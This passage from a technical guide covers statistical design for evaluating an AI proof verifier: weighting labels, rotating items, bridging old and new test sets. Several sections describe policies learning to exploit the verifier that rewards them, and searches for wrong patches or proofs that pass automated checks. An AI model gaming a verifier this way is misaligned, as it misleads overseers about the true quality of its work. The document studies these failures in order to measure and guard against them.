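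Weighting removes the bias, but some estimates may still be imprecise. In the example of 1,000 proofs, the sensitivity estimate depends heavily on the three correct proofs among the 35 labelled rejections. With only one such proof, the estimate would have been 98%, and with five it would have been 92%. The 95% margin is about 5 points for sensitivity and 1.5 for specificity, whereas a simple random sample of 300 would give margins of about 3 and 6 points. Labelling every accepted proof is therefore reasonable if the team mainly wants the false-positive rate, though it took 685 labels here. A random sample of 300 would estimate sensitivity more precisely.

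Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its reported confidence, sampled each group at random and weighted the results by group size. They then tested how to divide the labels among the groups. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels, and 2.5 points when larger groups got proportionally more. Neither method was biased, even though the model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses a similar design, in which automatic scores help decide which items people label but the final averages contain only human judgments.

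Weighting by verdict fails if selection also depends on something the team didn't record. For example, the mathematicians might pick the 35 rejected proofs that look most promising instead of choosing at random, and find that 10 are correct. Giving each a weight of 10 would produce an estimate of 100 wrongly rejected proofs instead of 30, and an estimated sensitivity of 85%. Random selection with recorded probabilities, as described earlier, prevents this.

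The child psychology pilot study *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* departed from this. It planned follow-up assessments for all 85 children whom a screening protocol had classed as at risk. Of the 205 low-risk children, it included only the first 92 to enrol. The analysis used Begg and Greenes' correction, which is valid here only if the later low-risk children resembled the first 92.

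If selection depends only on the verdict, the shares of accepted and rejected proofs that are correct can be estimated without weights. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes this point about medical tests, and adds that it no longer holds if other information about the patient influences who gets checked. In the example, 570/650, or 88%, of accepted proofs are correct, the same share as in the full 1,000.

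Selection by verdict can also affect comparisons of verifiers. For example, Huang and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 0.62 for their fine-tuned verifier, but this figure applies only to answers that the rule-based checker hadn't accepted. The verifier's sensitivity on all the policy's answers could be quite different.

When the mathematics team compares its old verifier with a new one, it may want to label every proof on which they disagree and 10% of those on which they agree. It can then weight the disagreements by 1 and the agreements by 10, and calculate both verifiers' error rates from the same labels. Medical researchers have extended Begg and Greenes' method in a similar way. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for three screening tests.

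### When the team keeps a verifier's failures

Suppose the team has collected 1,000 wrong proofs. Verifiers A and B each reject 800 of them, so both have a specificity of 0.80. They both accept 120, and each also accepts 80 that the other rejects. The team used verifier A in training and keeps the 200 proofs it wrongly accepted as a difficult test set. On this set, verifier A scores zero by construction. Verifier B rejects 80 of the 200, so it scores 40% and looks much better, although the two are equally good at rejecting wrong proofs across the full collection.

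The same test set can make an unchanged verifier appear to improve. Model judges often vary between runs, so some of the 200 failures may have been due to chance. If verifier A is equally likely to accept or reject each of 50 of these proofs on another run, it will reject about 25 of them. A team that had just adjusted the verifier's prompt might credit the adjustment with fixing 25 errors.

Researchers encountered this problem in tests of question-answering models before language-model judges were common. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four existing test sets and removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model. They repeated this with 18 models, all now out of date, and tested every model on each filtered set. A model almost always fell several places in the ranking on the sets it had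 been used to filter, and it never rose.

Similar signs appeared in tests where people had written questions to fool a particular model. On two rounds of one such test, ANLI, most models scored at about chance, but RoBERTa-Large, the model the question writers had tried to fool, scored well below chance. Only two of the models in the study had been targeted this way, so this evidence is weaker than the filtering results.

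Filtering also made rankings unstable. Most models scored 80–90% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. With the scores so close together, a few questions could change the order. Five people had labelled each question, and they agreed less often on those that remained after filtering with stronger models. In a trusted set, a mathematician may have mislabelled a proof that seems to have fooled the verifier, so the team should have such proofs graded twice.

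More recent work on verifiers shows that the measured failure rate depends on how hard someone looked for failures. Gupta and Joshi cite a project that searched for incorrect software patches that would still pass a benchmark's tests. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt at each, and for 28.5% with repeated attempts. In Ray's experiments, the suspect arithmetic verifier failed on 51% of the cases in the first test set that the strict verifier rejected. The rate for the same verifier rose to 100% after one round in which the program kept the failures and altered them further.

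Even so, failures are worth collecting because random sampling finds rare ones slowly. Ray's search tried responses from a prepared pool and found an exploit of the buggy arithmetic verifier within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four attempts in all 100. The bugs were planted and the pool was designed to expose them, so real exploits may take longer to find.

Collected failures also show which repairs work. When Ray required the arithmetic verifier to look for a clearly marked final answer, false acceptances fell from 100 of 120 wrong responses to 28. A check for contradictory answers removed none of those 28, while stricter reading of numbers removed them all. Phang and colleagues see value in difficult test sets, since models may score so highly on ordinary ones that further progress is hard to measure. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a set's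 difficulty with the model that helped select its questions.

The mathematics team can keep verifier A's failures as a checklist for new verifiers, with a note of how it found each one. To compare verifiers A and B fairly, the team needs proofs chosen without regard to either verifier's mistakes, such as the wrong proofs in a random batch. Alternatively, it can add a random tenth of the 800 proofs that verifier A rejected and give each a weight of 10. Verifier B would accept about 8 of these 80, so it would have an estimated 120 + 8 × 10 = 200 false acceptances, the same as verifier A. This works because the team knows how it selected each proof from the original 1,000. It can't calculate weights for failures found by a deliberate search because it has no selection probabilities for them.

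## Choosing how many items to keep and how many to replace

Comparing verifiers, estimating the current error rate and testing for old failures each need different proofs, but the team has only 300 readings a month, so it has to decide how much of its trusted set to carry over each month. Official statisticians have long faced the same decision in repeated surveys of one population, such as monthly employment surveys.

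### What survey statisticians recommend

Patterson worked out much of the theory in 1950, and Cochran's textbook on sampling condensed it into three rules. Keeping the same sample is best for measuring change between occasions. Drawing a new sample each time is best for measuring an average over all occasions. For measuring the current level, keeping everything and replacing everything are equally precise, and replacing part of the sample may be better than either.

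The first two rules follow from how sampling error behaves when the same people are surveyed again. If a sample happens to contain too many people with steady jobs and they answer twice, the excess affects both results and mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the same people answer every month, the excess doesn't cancel in the yearly average, because it affects every month's result.

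Most large surveys have several purposes, so they compromise by keeping part of the sample and replacing the rest. *Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys* (Cantwell, 2008) describes the US labour force survey, which interviews each household for four months, drops it for eight, then interviews it for four more. Three quarters of the households therefore stay in the sample from one month to the next, and half are the same as a year earlier. Canada's survey keeps each household for six months in a row. NASS, the US agriculture department's statistics service, replaces 20% of the land segments in its area sample each year.

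### How overlap makes a change easier to measure

Suppose the team checks n items on each of two occasions, and a share k of them appear on both. An item scores 1 if the verifier's verdict is correct and 0 if wrong. Let s² be the variance of these scores, and r the correlation between one item's scores on the two occasions.

Each occasion's average has a variance of s²/n. Only the kept items link the two averages. There are kn of them, and each has a covariance of rs² with itself on the other occasion, so the covariance between the averages is kn × rs²/n², or krs²/n. The variance of a simple difference is therefore

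s²/n + s²/n − 2krs²/n = (2s²/n)(1 − kr)

With 300 items and an accuracy of 90%, s² is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If r is 0.8, about 25 of the 30 errors on the first occasion recur on the second. The standard error of the change is then about 2.4 percentage points with no overlap, 1.9 with half the items kept and 1.1 with all kept.

Overlap has the opposite effect on an average, making it less precise. With a new sample of 300 items every month, the twelve-month average has a standard error of 0.5 points. If the team used the same 300 items all year, and r was 0.8 between every pair of months, the standard error would be 1.6 points, only slightly less than the 1.7 points for a single month.

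When only some items overlap, subtracting one month's level from the other's doesn't make the best use of the overlap. Cantwell shows that with half the sample kept and r at 0.8, the best estimate of change gives the kept half five sixths of the weight. This reduces the standard error in the example from 1.9 points to 1.4. But the estimated change then no longer equals the difference between the two monthly levels. Statistical agencies usually insist that the two figures agree, but a small team can report both and explain the gap.

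### How much to keep for the current level

The kept items also help to measure the current level, because the team can compare them with the rest of last month's sample to find out whether they were unusually easy or hard.

Suppose the verifier was right on 90% of last month's 300 items but on 93% of those the team kept. This month it is right on 91% of the kept items. They were 3 points too easy last month, and with r at 0.8 the team should expect about 2.4 points of that to persist, so the adjusted figure is 91 − 2.4 = 88.6%. The adjusted figure has a variance of

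(1 − r²)s²/(kn) + r²s²/n

The new items give a separate estimate with a variance of s²/((1 − k)n). The team averages the two, giving more weight to the one with the smaller variance. The combined estimate is most precise when

k = q/(1 + q), where q = √(1 − r²)

and its variance is then (s²/2n)(1 + q). With r = 0.8, q is 0.6 and the best share to keep is 37.5%, or about 112 of the 300 items. The variance is 20% lower than with a completely new or completely unchanged sample, which is worth as much as 75 extra labels. Because q can't be larger than 1, the best share is never above 50%, a limit that *Composite Estimation for SIPP Annual Estimates*, a US Census Bureau document on an income survey, also takes from Cochran.

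The table gives standard errors in percentage points for the same example. The third column uses the formula for the best weighting in Kolenikov and Angeles (2006), *On Reuse of Clusters in Repeated Studies*, which replaces the factor 1 − kr with (1 − r)/(1 − (1 − k)r).

| Share kept | Change, simple difference | Change, best weighting | Current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
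| 50% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The exact share of items kept has little effect on the precision of the current-level estimate, so a team that cares about both level and change can keep half or more. But the gains depend on r. Cantwell considers 0.8 realistic for whether somebody has a job, but suggests about 0.5 for whether somebody is unemployed, and 0.2 or even 0 for other characteristics. At r = 0.5, the best share to keep for estimating the current level rises to 46%, but the variance falls by only 7%.

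### Old proofs are not part of the new population

Unlike a household that answered a survey in May and still belongs to the population in June, a proof that the policy wrote in March is not a sample of what it writes in June. Kolenikov and Angeles note that their results assume an unchanged population, which they call restrictive, and they suggest adding new units if the population has changed.

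If the team ignores this, the formula can be badly misleading. If it keeps every proof, an unchanged, deterministic verifier repeats all its verdicts, so r is 1 and the team would report zero change with no uncertainty. But in the June example, the verifier's agreement with the mathematicians on the policy's current proofs had fallen from 84% to 72%. On a hybrid set of 100 March proofs and 200 June proofs, agreement would be 76%, which is wrong for both months. The team should report agreement on the March and June proofs separately.

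The formula does apply when the verifier changes, because we are then comparing two verifiers on the same proofs. With a frozen set of 100 proofs, an accuracy of 84% and r = 0.8 between the old and new versions, the standard error of the change is 2.3 points. With two separate random batches of 300 proofs each, it would be 3.0 points. The frozen set therefore measures the change more precisely with a third as many proofs per version, but only for proofs like March's.

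It also needs no new labels. If the old version of the verifier is still available, the team can run both versions on every labelled proof it has, including this month's. Both versions will then have judged the same proofs, however often the team has replaced items. The share of items kept matters for this comparison only when the team no longer has the old version and must rely on its stored verdicts.

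### Keeping the problems but not the proofs

When the policy changes, the team can use overlap by keeping the same problems and having the current policy write new proofs. Each problem is then like a household in a monthly survey, and the new proof is like that household's answer for the current month.

The correlation is weaker, though, because each score depends partly on luck. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) writes a model's score on a question as s = x + ε, where x is its average score on that question over many attempts and ε is the luck of one attempt. Two models' luck is unrelated even on the same question, so their scores are correlated only if the same questions tend to be hard for both. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so one third of the variance in its scores comes from the questions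 and two thirds from luck. Even if exactly the same questions were hard for two policies, r would then be only 1/3.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports measurements from more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. As a rule of thumb, the variance of the difference between two models' scores on the same questions is about the same as the variance of one model's score. Since the variance of the difference is 2(1 − r) times that of one score, r must be about 0.5. In the example with 300 items and 90% accuracy, keeping every problem would then give a standard error of 1.7 points for the change, compared with 2.4 if every problem were new and 1.1 if every problem were kept and r were 0.8.

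Wang measured whether models answered correctly, not whether a verifier judged them correctly, so r could be higher or lower for the mathematics team. The team can estimate it after two months by counting the problems the verifier misjudged in both months. If the verifier made 30 errors each month on the same 300 problems, about 16 shared errors would mean r = 0.5, while 3 would be expected by chance.

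Keeping problems helps specificity less than overall accuracy, because only problems with a wrong proof in both months link the two specificity estimates. Suppose the team keeps all 300 problems, 120 proofs are wrong each month, and the correctness of a problem's two proofs has a correlation of 0.5 across months. About 84 problems will have a wrong proof both times, so the overlap for specificity is only 70%.

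#### What the new proofs cost

Keeping problems gives a more precise comparison for the same money, but it doesn't save any labels, since 300 new proofs need 300 readings whether the problems are old or new. Kolenikov and Angeles likewise compare the cost of observing one unit on both occasions with the cost of observing two different units, one on each occasion. For a simple difference, it is always best to keep everything or nothing. At r = 0.5, complete replacement is better only if two readings for the same problem cost more than twice as much as two readings for different problems. The second reading for the same problem may well be cheaper, since the mathematician already knows the problem.

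Familiarity can also bias the labels. Cantwell warns that respondents and interviewers may behave differently after repeated contact. A mathematician who found a subtle gap in May may look for the same gap in June and judge old problems more strictly than new ones. The team can reduce this bias by giving each old problem to someone who hasn't graded it before. But the team then loses any saving in reading time, and differences between graders affect the comparison, so it should assign graders at random.

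A team could also label several proofs of each problem to average out the luck. In Miller's example, two attempts per question reduce the variance of a score by a third and four reduce it by half. Wang finds that luck usually contributes more to the difference between two models than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, the difference between two typical models must be about 8 points to be statistically significant if each answers every question once. Averaging over many answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

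HumanEval checks answers by running programs, so extra answers take no expert time. With a fixed number of readings the calculation is different. If the team pays for N labels a month and spends K of them on each problem, the variance of the change is

(2/N)[K(V − C) + E]

where V is the variance that comes from differences between problems, C is the covariance of those differences between the two months, and E is the variance due to luck. This assumes that V and E are the same in both months. V − C can't be negative, so a larger K never helps. The team should label one proof for each of 300 problems rather than three proofs for each of 100, unless it has too few problems. If it does label several proofs of a problem, it should average them before calculating a standard error. Treating related items as independent can be a serious mistake. On a reading test with many questions about each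 passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's method from two models to several that answer the same questions. The mathematics team could use it to compare six consecutive monthly policies together instead of testing each pair separately.

#### Avoiding labels that cancel

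When comparing two policies, you don't need to label a response that both give to the same prompt, because its score cancels from the difference between their scores. *Scoring What Matters* uses this in a method for choosing which responses to score before any are scored.

Policies sampled independently rarely produce identical text, so the method works best with linked sampling. The older policy writes a response, and the newer one reuses it with probability min(1, p_new/p_old), where p_new and p_old are each policy's probability of writing it. Otherwise, the newer policy draws from the responses it is more likely to write than the older policy is. Each policy's outputs still follow their usual distribution. In controlled updates to two small models, the method removed 56% and 90% of the scoring that remained after repeated responses were scored only once. In three reinforcement-learning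 runs, linked sampling and selective scoring together reduced the recorded cost of comparisons by 46–51% at similar precision.

These savings probably won't carry over to proofs written a month apart, because the newer policy will rarely repeat a long proof word for word. They are more plausible for checkpoints a few hours apart. The method also can't reduce the labels needed to estimate the current level, because a response that both policies produce cancels out of the difference between them but still counts towards the current average.

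### What retraining experiments can and cannot tell

Teams that retrain a verifier have to make a similar decision about its training data. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of 1,000 prompts each. In each round, they collected preferences on the latest policy's responses, trained a new reward model and then trained the policy against it. They simulated the human labels with a much larger reward model and used its score as the measure of true quality.

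In one comparison, training on the accumulated labels from all rounds gave consistently better policies than training on the latest round alone or on a mixture of rounds the size of a single round. All three methods were much better than stopping after the first round, where heavy optimization eventually drove the true score below zero.

This result is weaker evidence for keeping everything than it appears, because by the fourth round the pooled data contained labels for 4,000 prompts and the alternatives only 1,000. Wolf and colleagues attribute the advantage to the larger training set. The latest round and the mixture were the same size, so comparing them comes closest to testing keeping against replacing, and the mixture was only slightly better. The policy also restarted from the same point in every round of these runs, so earlier responses may have stayed more relevant than they would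 for a policy that keeps training.

The experiment also concerns training data, where an old example is useful if it helps the reward model score new ones. In a trusted set, old examples directly affect the estimate of the current error rate, and adding more can make it worse. The mathematics team can reasonably save its retired labels for retraining the verifier, but proofs used for training can no longer be used to test it. The simplest solution is to assign each retired proof at random to either training or testing when it enters the archive, and never move it.

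### Dividing 300 readings a month

The survey formulas assume that a kept item uses as much of the budget as a new one. Here the verifier can rescore the frozen set and the archive without any readings, so they take budget from the rolling batch only when someone has to build, check or extend them. The team has already used one month's budget on its frozen set of 100 proofs. The table shows how it might use the following months' budgets under two priorities.

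| Part | Priority: changes in the verifier | Priority: current error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen core | 120 readings | 30 readings |
| Rolling batch | 150 readings | 240 readings |
| Archive | 30 readings | 30 readings |

The first allocation suits a team that uses a hosted model as its judge and expects the provider to replace it. Each month, the mathematicians blindly regrade 30 frozen proofs to check whether their own grading standard has changed. They use the other 90 readings to prepare a second frozen set. Proofs from the rolling batch already have one reading, so each needs only a second and, if the two disagree, a third. The team can therefore prepare at least 45 proofs a month and have another 100 within three months. Using both sets would reduce the standard error for a change of verifier from 2.3 points to 1.6.

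This makes the estimate from the rolling batch less precise. With 150 random proofs in March's proportions, about 60 are wrong, so the 95% margin of error on specificity is 11 points. That is acceptable if the policy changes slowly or if the verifier isn't used to train it.

When the verifier supplies the reward, the second allocation is safer, because the policy can find a weakness in the verifier even if the verifier hasn't changed. The team spends only the 30 regradings on its frozen proofs. The 240 readings for the rolling batch cover 216 random proofs, 24 of them graded twice. About 86 of the 216 are wrong, which gives a margin of 9 points. If the training problems haven't changed, the team can reuse half of the previous month's problems and have the policy write new proofs for them, which makes month-to-month changes easier to measure without extra labels. If training has moved to harder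 problems, the team should draw the batch from those.

Both allocations set aside 30 readings for the archive, which has to hold old exploits because the current policy may no longer produce them. The team mainly uses these readings to check apparent verifier errors a second time before adding them to the archive. At March's rates, a batch of 216 proofs contains about 35 errors (22 false acceptances and 13 false rejections), so 30 readings cover most of them. Corrected labels should apply only to the archive, since rereading only the disagreements would bias the batch's error rates in the verifier's favour.

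A team can change its split later. A team using the first split should move readings to the rolling batch when it starts using the verifier as a reward, or when the acceptance rate rises without any improvement on problems with known answers. A team using the second can move readings back to the frozen set when the provider announces a new model, if it has time to label the extra frozen proofs and record the old version's verdicts on them before the provider withdraws that version.

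## Replacing items without breaking the comparison over time

Every time the team replaces proofs in its trusted set, the verifier's score can change even though the verifier is the same. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested national samples of American students since 1969, had this problem in 1986. Its reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds fell sharply from their 1984 levels, while those for 13-year-olds did not. Rothman (1988) reports in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that NAEP's director found the drops "unbelievable", and that staff who asked test publishers and state officials learned of no similar decline on other tests.

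Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. That left the changes to the test, whose effect they couldn't estimate from the data they had. NAEP therefore gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to students in 1988. The resulting report, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), attributed most of the apparent decline to the 1986 test's use of old questions in a new context. Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, adds that the report also found a slight real decline at all ages, which had reversed by 1988, and called the results "not fully understood".

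An outside panel had already blamed the test's design and administration. According to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988), the main causes the panel suspected were that students took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had to answer more background questions. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented and argued that the decline was real, partly because schools had moved away from phonics.

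The 1990 report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended using new items for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. Under this rule, the mathematics team would label new proofs in June, run the verifier on both old and new proofs in June and July, and count the new ones in the trend only from the June-to-July comparison onwards.

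### One test that stays the same and one that changes

NAEP now runs a long-term trend test, which keeps its questions and procedures nearly unchanged, and a main test, which follows current curricula. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, dates the split to the aftermath of the anomaly, but Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, traces it to a redesign that took effect in 1984.

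In *NAEP Trends*, Beaton and Chromy (2010) compared the two tests in mathematics from 1990 to 2009 and in reading from 1992 to 2009. They put the scores on a common scale and fitted a straight line to each series, which gave these average changes in points per year.

| | Updated test | Nearly unchanged test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, elementary school | +1.48 | +0.78 |
| Mathematics, middle school | +0.92 | +0.68 |
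| Mathematics, high school | +0.48 | +0.15 |
| Reading, elementary school | +0.48 | +0.68 |
| Reading, middle school | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Reading, high school | −0.49 | −0.27 |

The two tests agree on the direction of change in every row, and Beaton and Chromy call the results "highly similar". The differences are statistically significant only in elementary and middle-school mathematics. In elementary mathematics, the updated test shows a gain of about 15 points over ten years, compared with 8 on the other test. The other rows are based on few rounds of testing, so real differences there could have gone undetected. One test also sampled students by grade and the other by age, so the gap can't be attributed to the questions alone.

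The questions were frozen, but their meaning still changed. Kolen cites a science question about acid rain that became easier between 1978 and 1988, presumably because the news had begun to cover the subject. By 2004, the science questions were so out of date that NAEP's governing board left science out of the long-term test.

Scoring can also cause problems. In 2025, according to NAEP, a scanner recorded some answers as missing because students had ticked or circled the ovals instead of filling them in, and staff had to recover the answers by hand. Similarly, a program that extracts a verifier's verdicts could record some as missing if the verifier starts to phrase them differently.

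### Running the old and new sets side by side

When NAEP modernised the long-term test in 2004, it gave the old and new versions in the same year and published both results. Haertel notes that they differed by just a few points. Testing specialists call this a bridge study. In *Measuring Change in a Changing World*, Ho (2022) grades such studies as bronze, silver or gold. A bronze study includes a few old questions in the new test, a silver study uses both complete tests at the changeover, and a gold study uses both tests on two successive occasions.

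Strong links between tests are easier to establish for verifiers than for students, because a verifier can take both tests in full. *Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026) explains that when different students take different tests, analysts usually have to assume that the groups are equally able or give both groups some common questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses the fact that models can take several tests to put large benchmarks, with 627 to 5,600 items after filtering, on common scales. It divides a benchmark into parts, analyses each separately, and links them through the models that answered every part.

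For the mathematics team, the procedure has four steps:

1. Label the new set while the old one is still in use, and run the same verifier on both.
2. Have the mathematicians regrade a random sample of the old proofs, mixed unmarked into the new batch.
3. Run a second verifier on both sets.
4. Publish both scores for the changeover month and mark the break in the series.

The proofs in the second step are bridge items, meaning items the team scores or labels with both sets. Any old proofs the team carries over into the new set are bridge items too. In Ho's bronze case, where the old verifier is no longer available, only these shared proofs and the verifier's stored verdicts on them connect the two periods.

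The verifier's prompt and settings should be identical for both sets, including whether it sees one proof per call or several. Changing them would be the nearest equivalent to the changed context in the 1986 test. Sunkavalli found that when a judge scored different qualities of an essay in a single call, the scores tended to reflect one overall impression, and that using separate calls halved this effect.

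Scores from an old and a new trusted set can't be linked if the sets measure different things. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends running the same candidates under both versions of a revised benchmark, but limits the comparison to versions with the same target. If the new set asks the verifier to find the first wrong step instead of judging the whole proof, the team should start a new series.

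### A worked example

Suppose the verifier agrees with the mathematicians on 273 of the 300 old proofs, a score of 0.91, and on 252 of the 300 new ones, a score of 0.84. The same verifier judged both sets, so the 7-point gap is due to the items. Without the side-by-side run, the team would see the score fall from 0.91 to 0.84 at the changeover and might look for a fault in a verifier that had not changed.

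To continue the old series, the team can add 7 points to scores on the new set. If an updated verifier scores 0.86 on the new proofs in July, its linked score is 0.93, an improvement of 2 points. The linked score is only for comparing verifiers over time. The updated verifier is still right on only 86% of the policy's current proofs, and the 7 added points may offset the new failures that the team refreshed the set to find.

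The regraded proofs show whether the labels contributed to the gap. Suppose the verifier agrees with the original labels on 55 of 60 regraded proofs but with the new labels on only 52. Agreement falls 5 points on the same proofs, so most of the 7-point gap might come from stricter grading. A difference of three proofs could easily be chance, but it would justify regrading more of the old set before publishing the link.

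For these 600 proofs the gap is exact, as long as the verifier gives the same verdicts on every run. If the team treats it as the difference between the two kinds of proof in general, it has a standard error of

√(0.91 × 0.09/300 + 0.84 × 0.16/300) ≈ 0.027

or about 2.7 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 2 to 12 points.

### When the gap depends on the verifier

Adding 7 points to every score assumes the new set is equally hard for every verifier. The team can test this with a second verifier, B, which it built independently and has never used as a reward.

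| | Old set | New set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 0.91 | 0.84 | −7 points |
| Verifier B | 0.86 | 0.87 | +1 point |

The gaps differ by 8 points. If exactly one of the two verifiers is right on 33 of the old proofs and 39 of the new ones, this difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so it probably isn't due to chance. A link based on verifier A would give verifier B a score of 0.94 on the old scale, but B actually scored 0.86 on the old proofs.

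This pattern is plausible when verifier A supplies the reward, because the policy learns to write the wrong proofs that A accepts. In that case no single number can link the two sets. The team should publish all four scores and say that verifier A was better on the old proofs and verifier B is better on the new ones. Ho warns against starting the new line a little above or below the end of the old one, a common way to draw such a break, because it suggests that a simple shift would join them.

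Educational testing has more flexible links, which let the gap depend on how able the test taker is. In the Rasch model, the probability of success on an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

where θ is the test taker's ability and β the item's difficulty. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses this model to add new items to a test of language models without changing its scale. A panel of reference models first attempts a pool of generated items. The method keeps an item if at least one panel model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time, since the others reveal little about the panel's abilities. The items it keeps fix the scale, and newly generated items can join it later. The scale becomes unreliable for a model well outside the panel's range, so the method then generates new items near the limit of what that model can do.

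If all the proofs in a set were equally difficult, verifier A's fall from 0.91 to 0.84 would correspond to a rise of 0.66 in their difficulty, β. The same rise would take a weaker verifier from 0.75 to 0.61, a loss of 14 points instead of 7. It would also take verifier B from 0.86 to 0.76, but B scored 0.87. The Rasch model allows verifiers to differ in ability, but it assumes that a harder item is harder for all of them.

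That assumption often fails for AI benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, uses ten benchmarks as common reference points for models from different years. It tests whether each benchmark gives models of similar capability similar scores, whatever their year. Six of the nine benchmarks it could test failed. The paper excludes those six as possibly contaminated, because newer models may have been trained on the questions, though a failed test doesn't prove that they were.

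A more direct test compares models from before and after a benchmark's release, since the earlier ones can't have trained on it. This wasn't possible for seven of the paper's ten benchmarks, which had no results from earlier models. For one of them, all 133 models came after the benchmark's release. The mathematics team can avoid this problem by keeping an old version of its verifier running and scoring every new set with it as well.

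The team may also want to pick bridge items that don't favour particular verifiers. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) selects a subset of benchmark items in a similar way. It uses models from half of the developers to find items that don't favour a particular model family, then scores models from the other half on those items, so a model's own results never affect which items it is scored on.

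### How errors build up over several refreshes

If the team replaces its set every quarter, comparing the first set with the one a year later takes four links. When the links are independent, their variances add, so the standard error after m links is √m times that of one link. After four, it is

√4 × 2.7 ≈ 5.4 points

and the 95% margin is more than 10 points either way. By then the team could hardly tell a verifier that had improved by 5 points from one that had got worse by 5.

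Links are independent if the team draws fresh samples of proofs for each one. It can do better by using the whole of each set twice, once when the set comes in and once when it goes out. A set that happens to be easy then makes one link too small and the next too large, and the errors mostly cancel. Let v be the variance of a score on one set, about 0.00036 here, and r the correlation between successive verifiers' results on the same proofs. The variance after m links is then

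2v + 2v(m − 1)(1 − r)

With r = 0.8, four links have a standard error of 3.4 points instead of 5.4.

Neither formula covers errors that always go in the same direction. If the policy keeps learning to exploit whichever verifier is in use, each link might overstate the general rise in difficulty by 2 points. After four links, the error would be 8 points, and larger samples wouldn't reduce it.

The alternative is to link every new set directly to the first one. Ho compares this design to an oak that resists the wind and eventually breaks, because the original items become less relevant every year. He prefers a bamboo-like test that retires common items gradually and is meant to give good comparisons only within a moving window of four to eight years. NAEP combines the two approaches in its long-term test. It analyses each round together with the previous one, then links the result to a scale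 from the 1980s.

The mathematics team can also use both methods. It can use the chain of links to measure changes over the last few refreshes, and compare any two verifiers over a longer period by running both on the original frozen set. The frozen-set comparison needs no links, but it applies only to proofs like those in that set.

### Which items to retire, and when

Retiring too many items weakens the comparison with earlier results, as it did in NAEP's early mathematics assessments. NAEP published about half of its mathematics questions after the first assessment in 1973 and about a third after the second, and never reused a published question. So few of the 1973 questions remained in later tests that NAEP could only estimate that year's average by extrapolation. NAEP's *Context Effects* (2008) describes a more cautious policy, under which NAEP replaces only a limited number of question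 blocks after each round and keeps the trend questions in identical forms with identical timings.

The team can usually keep a proof with a wrong label in the set by correcting the label and rescoring the old verdicts against it. They need to retire the proof only if the mathematicians can't agree on a verdict.

An obsolete guideline affects many proofs at once. If the team decides that proofs with minor omissions should pass, it should relabel every proof that has the middle grade. If it can't do that, it should retire all of them, including those on which the verifier's judgment already agrees with the new rule.

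Exposure in training is harder to repair. The team should remove any proof from the trend if it has appeared in the verifier's training data or as an example in its prompt, even if the verifier still gets it wrong. The team may also have to remove close paraphrases of that proof and other proofs of the same problem with the same flaw.

Whenever the team retires a proof, it should recalculate the earlier scores without that proof, so that the scores being compared cover the same proofs. If 30 of the 300 old proofs turn up in a training file in June, the team should recalculate the March score on the other 270 before comparing it with June's.

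All these rules have to apply regardless of the verifier's verdict. People tend to look for faults in the proofs that a verifier gets wrong, and they will often find some. If the team reviews the 27 old proofs that verifier A misjudged and drops 9 as ambiguous, its score rises from 273/300, or 0.91, to 273/291, or 0.94. If two further reviews each remove about a third of the remaining failures, the score reaches 273/281, or 0.97. The verifier hasn't changed, and every decision to drop a proof may have been reasonable, but rereading only the failures favours the verifier, as it also does in a rolling batch.

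Reviewing all 300 proofs without seeing the verdicts would avoid this, but it would use up a month's readings. A smaller check covers all 27 failures and a random 39 of the 273 successes. Suppose the mathematicians find 9 wrong labels among the failures and 1 among the 39 successes. That one represents about 7 among all the successes, so the corrected score is (273 + 9 − 7)/300, or about 0.92. Correcting only the failures would have given 0.94. The estimate is rough because it depends on a single wrong label, but it removes the bias in the verifier's favour.

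## Reading the frozen and rolling results together

Suppose the verifier agreed with the mathematicians on 92% of a batch of 300 proofs in spring and on 85% of a new batch of 300 in summer. In between, the team installed a new version of the verifier and the policy kept training. Either change, or both together, could explain the 7-point drop.

### Separating the verifier from the policy

The team can separate the two causes by running each verifier on each batch. The table gives the share of verdicts that match the mathematicians' labels.

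| | Old policy's proofs | New policy's proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Old verifier | 0.92 | 0.81 |
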